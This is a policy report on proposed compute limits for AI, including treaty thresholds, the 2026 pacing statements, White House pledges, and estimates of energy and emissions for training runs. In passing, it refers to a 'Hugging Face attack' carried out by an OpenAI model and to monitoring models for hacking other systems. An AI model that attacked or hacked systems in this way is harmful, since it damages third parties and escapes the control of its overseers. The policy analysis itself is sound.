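The treaty would create an Executive Council of the United States and China, which could admit other members later. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body under the council would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

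Much of the draft agreement comes from arms control. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 restricted the development of larger warheads by capping underground nuclear tests, whose size can be measured, at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty made navies scrap ships they already had, just as a limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid training runs that companies already do. START I, the American-Soviet treaty of 1991, required each side to tell the other where its strategic weapons were. The draft's short-notice inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention.

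Scher and colleagues accept that these precedents show only that governments can agree to such terms, not that the terms would work for AI. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea left it. Even one superintelligence could be disastrous, so the draft would deny large clusters to non-members and let members use sanctions, and eventually other means, to disrupt a project that seemed likely to build one.

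### Limits a thousand times apart

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, four of which specify thresholds. These four are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

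| Proposal | Ban on training above | Monitoring or licence above | Ban on processing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The strictest ban is a thousand times lower than the loosest, mainly because the proposals have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, so they set their limit below the computing power companies already use. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP lets companies continue for some time. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a ban at 10^27 would not have stopped any model known at the time. In the proposals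 with that ceiling, the licences matter more, because a regulator could refuse any run above 10^25 FLOP. The speed limit can also constrain companies before the ceiling does, since chips working at the maximum speed that Miotti and colleagues allow would take three years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

The proposals also leave different amounts of room for methods to improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 FLOP in a little over six years. The two limits could therefore reflect similar views of which systems are dangerous, if one is meant for next year and the other has to last into the 2030s.

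Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, so all these proposed limits are partly guesses. A high limit is easier for companies to accept because it restricts nothing they do now. But if OpenAI trained the model behind the Hugging Face attack with less than 10^27 FLOP, as seems likely, a ban at that level without strict licensing would not have prevented the attack.

### The calls to pace AI in 2026

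Support for slowing AI down grew a lot in 2026. A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI research could soon become automated and outrun people's ability to control the results. At one early count it had 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

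The statement calls for much less than the treaty. It urges the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools to use only if a slowdown becomes necessary. The statement includes no threshold and makes no demands of other governments. Its limited demands probably explain why so many people signed it. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz), Nate Soares, who runs the institute that published the draft treaty, thought the wording understated the danger.

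Amodei (2026) went further in September, proposing a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have. Next, companies in democracies would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

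In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for an American law, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He supports cooperation with China on safety but wants to keep the export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the essay backs three bills on chip controls. This gives China little reason to agree, because it would have to help slow AI down while the United States continued to restrict its supply of chips.

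The waiting period would also provide less time than Amodei wants. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates a delay of about four months, because a company would continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not independent.

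Lifland, who belongs to that group, prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international deal, with the draft treaty as one of two models. If China refused, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it had to.

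Other proposals focus on preparation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the United States and China to use their AI dialogue to write guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify compliance. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to earlier writing by Amodei, argues that such a coalition is too narrow. It proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification, in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would have a central role in setting standards. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed several leaders' calls for restraint at the UN in September but wanted practical measures.

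Some of the opposition is about who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the companies may want a slowdown because they are spending so much money, and that the government could use existing laws instead. These are good reasons not to let companies set the pace, but they are weaker objections to a treaty under which government inspectors approve training runs, since the companies would then lose control over the pace.

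Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody has settled what pacing means. Leicht expects governments to try it soon and worries that they will choose a bad mechanism if nobody has developed a good one. The vagueness also makes political support look stronger than it is. More than a thousand AI employees want the option of slowing down, but their statement doesn't commit them to a limit on FLOP.

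### Objections to a compute limit

If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold a year, a dangerous model that takes 10^24 FLOP now will take 10^22 in a little over four years. By then it would no longer need approval under the draft, and 16 H100s could train it in a week. The technical body could keep lowering the thresholds, but Koopmanschap and Barten show that hidden clusters become much harder to find as they get smaller.

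Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research into more capable general AI, including better training methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. They dislike this part of the plan but consider it necessary. They are probably right that a fixed FLOP limit won't work for long without this ban, so supporters of a lasting compute limit also have to defend restrictions on science. A limit without a research ban might still delay more capable AI by several years, though by less if AI is already speeding up the research, as Amodei believes.

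A country that obeys a ban could fall behind one that secretly ignores it. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China would inspect each other and also use their own intelligence agencies. They reject a unilateral halt by the United States because they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Anthropic has taken a similar view of pauses by a single company, and Fudan University researchers concluded from its report that both countries would have to take part.

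The gain from cheating depends on whether anyone can control a superintelligence. If nobody can, a country that builds one in secret will be destroyed along with everyone else, and both powers face something like a stag hunt. But a government that expects to control it sees an enormous prize, and no realistic inspection system will make cheating unattractive to it. The treaty therefore needs leaders who share its drafters' view of the danger, and the drafters admit that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to sign.

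A government could also openly withdraw from the agreement. Because the draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using current AI, a country that withdrew could start a large training run almost at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would force such a country to spend perhaps a decade rebuilding, but would also deprive everyone of the AI they use now. Scher and colleagues choose to keep the chips, the riskier option, because they think it is more politically acceptable.

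**Exclusion of developing countries.** Most countries have no large cluster and would have to accept rules made by the United States and China, which have the most. A university in Kenya could still buy 16 H100s and adapt an existing model to Swahili without permission, provided it used less than 10^22 FLOP. Training a larger model of its own would require permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. If Kenya stayed out of the treaty, it would have no legal way to run a large cluster.

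The treaty offers members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would also give up large training runs. But both would keep their existing chips, models and vetoes, while countries hoping to catch up would lose that chance for decades. Adding developing countries to the Executive Council would help, though it would also let more governments block a quick change to the thresholds.

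### Whether climate and safety advocates could share an agreement

A limit on training would save little electricity, even if the chips then stood idle. If H100s run at 40% of their peak speed and draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, a training run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 1 gigawatt-hour. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use about 1 terawatt-hour, or 0.2% of what the world's data centres used in 2025. The indirect effect might be larger, because companies would probably build fewer data centres if they could not use them to train better models.

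A cap on the number of new chips would do more. Koopmanschap and Barten find production caps in two of the eight proposals, one by Scher and colleagues and the other by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Fewer chips would use less electricity and leave inspectors fewer machines to track. In April the IEA projected that data centres would use 465 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. If a cap prevented all of that growth, it would avoid about 160 million tonnes of CO2 a year at today's average of 350 grams per kilowatt-hour. That is roughly 0.4% of energy-related emissions, too small a saving to persuade many governments by itself.

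Climate groups and safety officials would both benefit from an international register of large computing sites. It could list each site's location, owner, power capacity and electricity use, and safety officials would also want the number and type of chips. The two sides would have to agree on a minimum size. Sixteen H100s and their servers draw about 20 kilowatts, far below the 500 kilowatts at which the EU's reporting rule starts. Starting with sites above 10 megawatts would cover most of the electricity that worries climate groups and the clusters best suited to large training runs. The two sides would also disagree about secrecy, since climate campaigners want figures for each site made public, while arms-control data usually stays between governments.

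A pause on new data centres could also attract both climate campaigners and people worried about superintelligence, but the two groups would need different conditions for ending it. Most climate campaigners could accept a new site that brought its own wind farm and batteries, but those worried about superintelligence would consider 100,000 chips equally dangerous on clean power.

Climate and safety aims conflict most directly over efficiency. A method that trains the same model with a third of the compute saves electricity, so climate policy should encourage it. But it also makes a dangerous model easier to train below a compute threshold or in a hidden building, so Scher and colleagues would probably ban research into it. Supporters of more modest safety measures often want more data centres. IFP recommends preparing verification with China and, in the same report, asks Congress to ensure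 that companies can build data centres in America.

Few writers seem to connect the two causes, and most who do are American campaigners with domestic laws in mind. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) introduces a "Limits to AI Act" meant to restrict threats to both humanity and the natural world. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) appeals to voters' worries about AI and their opposition to data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders, who warns of grave risks to humanity from AI, has proposed a data-centre moratorium bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The Democratic Coalition's *Tell Congress* asks supporters to back the bill. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), by the blogger josefely, comes closest to an international case, listing data centres' CO2 emissions among the reasons for a slowdown that the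 two countries could verify.

Such a coalition has a large potential audience. In an October poll that josefely cites, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. But some people on each side distrust the other. According to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), many on the left think talk of grave danger exaggerates AI's power and benefits the big technology companies. Mowshowitz reports that some critics of the July statement dismissed it as joining forces with the "anti-datacenter crowd". Safety advocates who want support from AI companies and Republicans may prefer not to be associated with a campaign against data centres. The two groups could still support the same register and argue for separate limits.

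## The case against a global agreement

Climate campaigners and safety advocates disagree about what a global agreement should limit, and their opponents doubt that it should limit anything. Some opponents think restricting compute would weaken any country that did it. Others think worldwide rules are unattainable and that governments can manage without them. Still others expect AI to cut more emissions than it causes, so they think slowing it down would harm the climate.

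### Compute as national power

The US government argues most openly that computing power gives a country strategic power. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls unchallenged American leadership in AI a "national security imperative". The more chips a country has, the more AI systems it can run at once, and those systems increasingly do skilled work in research, industry, hacking and defence. On the 2025 figures, the United States could run about five times as many copies of the same model as China. If AI also speeds up the development of better AI, the leader may pull further ahead, and a country that limited its computing power might never catch up. The climate benefit of an agreement looks small compared with that risk.

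Trump made a blunter version of the argument days after agreeing on an AI incident channel with Xi Jinping. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he described a race with no "second place". He asked "Why would I want to do anything?" and played down cooperation with China because the United States was leading.

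This is a strong argument against restraint by one country, but a weaker one against a limit that both countries obey, because a freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead. Defenders of the argument can reply that the United States would be giving up the competition in which it is furthest ahead, while China could go on improving its training methods and perhaps build clusters in secret. The risk from secret clusters depends on whether inspectors could find them.

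The administration also objects to global rules in principle. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told governments in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and that AI governance must be local. He called climate one of several "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for centralised control. He also offered other countries American chips and models, with export finance for developing countries that could not otherwise afford them. A government that hopes to get its first large AI cluster this way has a reason to stay out of an agreement that might delay the cluster.

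The United States will still sign international texts that require little of it. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China, in endorsing the summit's declaration.

The national-power argument also doesn't apply to every climate rule. A data centre can run as many chips on wind power and batteries as on gas, so a clean-power rule threatens the American lead only if it delays construction. It might do so where gas turbines arrive sooner than a grid connection. Two voluntary pacts from 2026 give a better idea of which conditions the administration will accept at home.

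### What the companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) says Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign. It also cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text.

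The accord is under 400 words long (New Vision, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control, none of which limits compute or electricity use. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess it independently, and a committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

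Trump called the tech leaders' AI self-regulation pledge "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories left open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. Musk compared it to companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each grading only its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*.

The original text had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

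The accord does show that the administration will tolerate some slowing of the AI race, and the companies will too. The day before the signing, OpenAI held back a new model over safety concerns, and Sam Altman said that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Opponents of a treaty can fairly say that American companies can slow down without one, although OpenAI's decision did not oblige any competitor to wait.

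The other pact concerns electricity bills. In February 2026, *White House eyes data center agreements amid energy price spikes* (Cai, Plautz and Bikales, 2026) described a leaked draft under which technology companies would pay for all the new power generation and grid upgrades their data centres needed. The companies would also secure enough water to avoid harming local supplies, and let grid operators cut power to new data centres during shortages. In return, the federal government would help speed up their grid connections.

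Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the final version of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) on 4 March. It keeps the central promise that companies will "build, bring, or buy" the power they need and pay for it whether they use it or not. They also promise to hire locally and, where possible, lend their backup generators to the grid in an emergency. The final version drops the earlier promises on water and on cutting power to new data centres. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (through SpaceX) later signed the September accord too.

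A presidential proclamation, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Federal Register, 2026), made the companies' pledge national policy but set no penalty for breaking it. Experts told OPB (*Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity prices*, 2026) that the federal government probably can't enforce the pledge, because states regulate most electricity supply. Lena Moffitt of the environmental group Evergreen Action added that customers can't check whether the companies keep their word.

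In July, 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data-centre developers and 23 Republican governors joined Trump's ratepayer pledge, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. Its signatories now far outnumber those of the Antalya AI Pledge and include most of the American companies that stayed away from Antalya.

The companies promise to use new or additional power plants, but they do not promise that the plants will be clean, which European campaigners also want. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists the pledge alongside the administration's efforts to keep 74 coal plants open. The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) includes among the pledge's successes a 900-megawatt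 campus in Abilene that will run on its own gas generators and batteries. At 80% load and 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, that campus would emit about 2.5 million tonnes a year, a tenth of the Harvard team's total for large American data centres.

So the administration is willing to make AI companies pay for some of the harm they cause. It seems to act on higher electricity bills because they fall on American voters, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. Most of the damage from American carbon emissions falls on people in other countries, who can't vote in the United States.

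### Living with different national rules

Other critics accept that some rules would be useful but have given up on making them global. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* describes 2025 as the year when the ideal of consistent worldwide rules gave way to incompatible ones in the EU, China, American states and dozens of other countries. On this view, the companies that learn to work with those differences will do best, and good practice will come from the banks, laboratories and city governments that use AI.

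The article is explicitly about how people use AI, not infrastructure such as chips and data centres, but its argument can be extended to data centres and in some ways fits them better. A data centre is a large building with a grid connection, so its host government can easily regulate it. Different places also need different rules, because Ireland is short of grid capacity, Quebec has plenty of hydropower, and much of Africa has almost no data centres to limit. When Ireland's first connection rules proved unsatisfactory, its regulator replaced them within about four years, probably faster than nearly 200 governments could have amended a treaty.

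A large market can also influence companies abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe wherever they were trained, and places extra duties on those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must document the compute and the known or estimated energy used in training. A Texas company that wants European customers therefore has to keep these records, even without an international agreement.

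But governments can demand documents from foreign developers much more easily than they can demand clean power. The EU could in principle refuse to admit a model trained on coal power, but it would then have to check which power plants were running in another country and would face the same difficulties as with a border charge. Different national rules work well when the harm stays within one country, as it does with local water shortages, grid failures and high bills. They work badly for carbon because developers can build across the border, as they did when Singapore stopped approving data centres. They would work even worse for a superintelligence that nobody could control, because one country with loose rules would be enough to endanger everyone.

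Small groups of willing states are supposed to deal with problems that national rules can't. A group formed to limit computing power could consist of just the United States and China, but neither is willing yet, and the countries that are willing have little computing power to limit.

Small groups of countries can do more on clean power, because they can change what is profitable elsewhere. Germany's subsidies for solar panels in the 2000s created a market that Chinese factories grew to serve, and panels became cheap enough for countries that had made no climate promises. If a group of European and Asian countries required data centres to match their electricity use with clean power every hour, long-lasting batteries might become cheaper in the same way. This would take longer than a binding global rule, but it wouldn't need American consent.

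### Whether AI will save more emissions than it causes

Some opponents of limits argue that slowing AI down would hurt the climate. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that it was better to bet on AI solving the problem than to constrain AI.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, also opposes a slowdown. Its *Greening AI* (2024) says that slowing the construction of computing infrastructure until clean power catches up is "not a sensible option", because it would delay digital services and open a new digital divide. Its *AI and Clean Energy* (2025) adds that data centres could bring investment in clean power to poorer countries, and describes a planned data centre in Kenya that would start at 100 megawatts and run on geothermal energy. Such investment is a good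 reason to exempt countries like Kenya from a cap, but not much of a reason to exempt Virginia.

The institute also supports some international action. It favours common metrics for AI's energy use and wants governments to coordinate through a programme linked to the COPs. It calls global standards critical to avoiding a "race to the bottom". Its position on disclosure is closer to that of the Antalya pledge's supporters than to that of the Trump administration.

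The two best-known estimates of the emissions AI could save were published in 2025. One is in *Green and intelligent*, by Nicholas Stern, an economist at the London School of Economics, and colleagues. The other is in the IEA's *Energy and AI* and is based on a scenario in which people widely adopt existing AI applications. Both are annual totals for 2035, so they can be compared with what data centres might emit that year.

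| | Stern and colleagues | IEA |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI saves emissions | Electricity, meat and dairy, cars | Mainly industry, transport and buildings |
| Saved in 2035 | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent | 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 |
| Emitted by data centres and AI in 2035 | 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes | About 0.35 billion tonnes |

Stern and colleagues estimate that AI would save about 1.8 billion tonnes by helping wind and solar power supply more of the world's electricity, and another 0.5 to 0.6 billion through cheaper electric cars and more shared journeys. It would save the remaining 0.9 to 3 billion tonnes by helping to develop tastier and cheaper substitutes for meat and dairy. At the top of that range, the substitutes take about half the market by 2035, which is a very optimistic assumption. But even without the food savings, the total would be about 2.3 billion tonnes,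 more than the highest estimate of AI's own emissions.

The IEA's scenario is more cautious because it leaves out discoveries AI might help make. It covers uses such as adjusting a building's heating to the weather, finding waste in factories and planning more efficient routes. In the scenario, these uses save about 5% of the world's energy-related emissions, four times what data centres would emit. The comparison slightly understates AI's net savings, because the data centres' emissions include those from work other than AI.

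The IEA also warned that nothing under way would ensure such wide adoption, and that without it the savings could be marginal. Factories need sensors and staff who understand the software, and grid operators need permission to use it. By the IEA's figures, offsetting the emissions from data centres would take a quarter of the savings in the scenario. That seems achievable, but data centres will produce those emissions whether or not anyone installs the software.

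Comparing total emissions with total savings also doesn't settle whether to slow construction, because a slowdown would remove only part of each. Stopping data centre growth now would avoid about 180 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035. It would harm the climate only if it prevented more than about an eighth of the savings in the IEA's scenario.

One argument against a global agreement is that limiting computing power would hold back AI that helps cut emissions. A well-designed agreement probably wouldn't do this. Demand for compute is growing mainly because of chatbots, coding agents and video, while most of the emissions savings come from much smaller systems. For example, better weather forecasts help grid operators predict wind and solar output, and Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather model from 2023, on 32 chips in about four weeks. Even at full speed, those chips would have done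 about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, a fiftieth of the level at which the strictest draft treaty would ban training.

Defenders of rapid growth have two good replies. The first is that a crude cap would make chips scarce, and a city's transport department might then lose out to a software company that could pay more. This is a reason to exempt useful applications from a cap. The second is that more capable AI might find better batteries or do the engineering work that now holds back adoption. This could be very important, but the IEA's figure is not evidence for it, because the figure excludes discoveries.

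Cheaper services can also raise consumption, which economists call a rebound effect. If AI cut the fuel needed for each taxi journey by 20% and lower fares led to 25% more journeys, total fuel use would stay the same. Self-driving cars could even increase emissions by drawing people away from trains and buses. Some companies also use AI to produce fossil fuels. In 2019 Microsoft said its technology could help ExxonMobil raise production in Texas and New Mexico by up to 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning that much oil would emit about 8 million tonnes of CO2 a year, though some of it would replace oil from elsewhere.

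Critics of a limit on compute usually reply that governments should address rebound with a carbon price on all emissions, because a limit would stop helpful uses of compute along with harmful ones. They are right in principle, but their argument supports a different climate agreement, which many opponents of AI limits, including the Trump administration, also oppose.

### Company climate targets

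The large technology companies offer their own climate targets as an alternative to regulation. The Tony Blair Institute gives these targets considerable weight, noting that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple made more than half of the world's corporate purchases of renewable power in 2023. Some have also paid extra for nuclear and geothermal projects that might otherwise have struggled to find a buyer.

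Their emissions have nevertheless gone up, according to the companies' own reports.

| Company | Main target | Change in reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | Up 23% from 2020 to 2024 |
| Google | Net zero by 2030, after halving emissions from 2019 | Up 51% from 2019 to 2024 |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | Up about 13% from 2020 to 2024 |

Amazon's figure includes its delivery business, so it is less informative about data centres than the other two. Microsoft's defenders can point out that its energy use rose by 168% over the same period, so its emissions grew much more slowly than its computing. Google reported that its data centres' energy emissions fell by 12% in 2024 while their electricity use rose by 27%.

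These results depend partly on clean-power contracts and certificates. Based on the power mix of the local grids, Microsoft's electricity emissions rose from about 4.3 million tonnes in 2020 to about 10 million in 2024. The contracts may have paid for wind and solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built, in which case the local figure overstates Microsoft's impact. But the company chooses both its target and how to measure progress, and faces no penalty if it misses.

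## Whether limiting carbon or electricity would limit AI

Microsoft's energy use has grown much faster than its reported emissions, so a limit on its emissions would have restrained its computing much less than a limit on its electricity. Neither limit would necessarily have stopped it from training a particular model. How much a limit on emissions, electricity or computing restrains the other two depends on the chips, the grid and training methods, and published figures are good enough to estimate this roughly.

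### From FLOP to tonnes of CO2

Two formulas connect a training run to its emissions:

energy = FLOP × power per chip ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the grid

Utilisation is the average fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it averages about 396 trillion. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 70 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the run uses 98 GWh, or about 0.02% of the electricity the world's data centres use in a year.

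The same run on Nvidia's newer GB200 takes a little over half the electricity. The figures below assume Nvidia's rated speed for that chip and power use of roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, as at OpenAI's site in Abilene.

| A run of 10^26 FLOP | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, FLOP per second | 989 trillion | about 2,500 trillion |
| Power per chip, with cooling | 1.4 kW | 2 kW |
| Chip-hours at 40% utilisation | 70 million | 28 million |
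| Electricity | 98 GWh | 56 GWh |
| CO2 at 400 g per kWh | 39,000 tonnes | 22,000 tonnes |
| CO2 at 50 g per kWh | 4,900 tonnes | 2,800 tonnes |

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4 trillion FLOP per second per watt, which is consistent with the H100's speed at the chip's own maximum draw of 700 watts. The allowance for power used by everything other than the chips may be too small, because Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes only about 40% of an AI data centre's power to the chips. That share would mean 1.75 kilowatts per H100 and 123 GWh for the run.

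A real training run suggests the opposite. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the energy used to train the final version of Grok 4 to what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That is roughly 320 GWh, including fuel for cars and heating. The comparison must include fuel, because the town's electricity alone would not have been enough to run the chips. The formula gives a higher figure, 490 GWh, for a run of Grok 4's estimated size, so its estimate of 98 GWh for 10^26 FLOP is probably right to within a factor of about 1.5.

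Both columns also assume that the chips use 16-bit numbers. The chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second at similar power, so a developer that switched to 8-bit numbers would need about half the electricity for the same number of FLOP. Negotiators of a treaty that counts FLOP would have to decide whether to count an 8-bit operation as a full operation.

### What a clean-power rule would restrict

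Moving the H100 run from the dirtier grid to the cleaner one avoids 34,000 tonnes of CO2 and leaves the computing unchanged. If clean power costs 2 cents more per kilowatt-hour, the developer pays about $2 million more. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost $140 million, so the rule adds less than 1.5% to that cost.

A clean-power rule therefore cuts carbon without limiting compute, as its supporters say, if two conditions hold. The power has to come from new sources, because a developer that buys the output of an existing dam may leave other customers relying on gas-fired power. The rule also must not delay construction much. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock of compute grows at the same rate, a rule that delayed every new site by three months would leave the world with about 20% less compute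 at any given date, and a six-month delay would leave it with 37% less.

Clean power takes longer to obtain at some sites but not at others. Ostrovsky reports that xAI used gas turbines to open a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days, whereas an American grid connection usually takes about two years. But the IEA doubts that on-site gas is faster for the industry as a whole. Turbines are scarce, and a site that relies on its own generators needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its computers use. Data centres that agree to cut their power use at peak times could also connect to the grid sooner. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could have 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% in this way, though the technical problems are considerable.

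### What an electricity cap would restrict

If governments capped the electricity use of the world's data centres at its 2025 level of 485 TWh a year, ten training runs of 10^27 FLOP on H100s would need only 2% of it. Each run would use about twice as much compute as training Grok 4 did. The companies that train the largest models could easily outbid most other users for this electricity, because electricity is a small part of their costs.

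AI companies could also take electricity from ordinary computing. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, estimates that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and that data centres for other work used more than twice as much as AI-focused ones. If AI companies bought half of the electricity that the other data centres use, they could double their consumption without breaching the cap. Chips have been getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If that continued for five years, each kilowatt-hour would provide 5.4 times as much compute. Together, the two changes would allow AI compute to grow about elevenfold by 2030.

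Without a cap, compute would grow about sixteenfold by 2030 if chips keep improving at the same rate and AI-focused sites triple their electricity consumption, as the IEA projects. If compute instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would increase nearly a hundredfold. A cap at the 2025 level would therefore slow the industry moderately if the IEA is right, and drastically if chip sales would otherwise continue on their present path.

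A cap could slow AI research as well as the construction of data centres. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If a company's research compute grows fourfold in a year and its labour stays the same, its software progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. If a cap left it with only the 40% gain in compute from better chips, progress would become 16% faster. The exponents are a modelling choice, and AI systems that do research add labour too, but researchers probably couldn't test as many ideas without the chips to run the tests. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules restricting research compute. An electricity cap would restrict it indirectly, though a company could protect its research by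 serving fewer customers.

Limits on individual sites would affect large runs more directly. At a site with 10 megawatts, a 10^26 FLOP run would take more than 400 days on H100s and nearly 8 months on GB200s. A developer could get around a site limit by connecting several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, and Ostrovsky expects companies to link data centres once they outgrow single power plants.

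Governments would also need to agree on which buildings a cap covers. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* compares the IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025 with 788 TWh from the Energy Institute, an industry body whose figure includes cryptocurrency mining. A cap based on the larger figure would do little to restrain AI if miners could sell their allowance to AI companies.

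### Training, research and inference

A compute threshold applies to single training runs, so its direct effect on emissions depends on how much of AI's electricity those runs use. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

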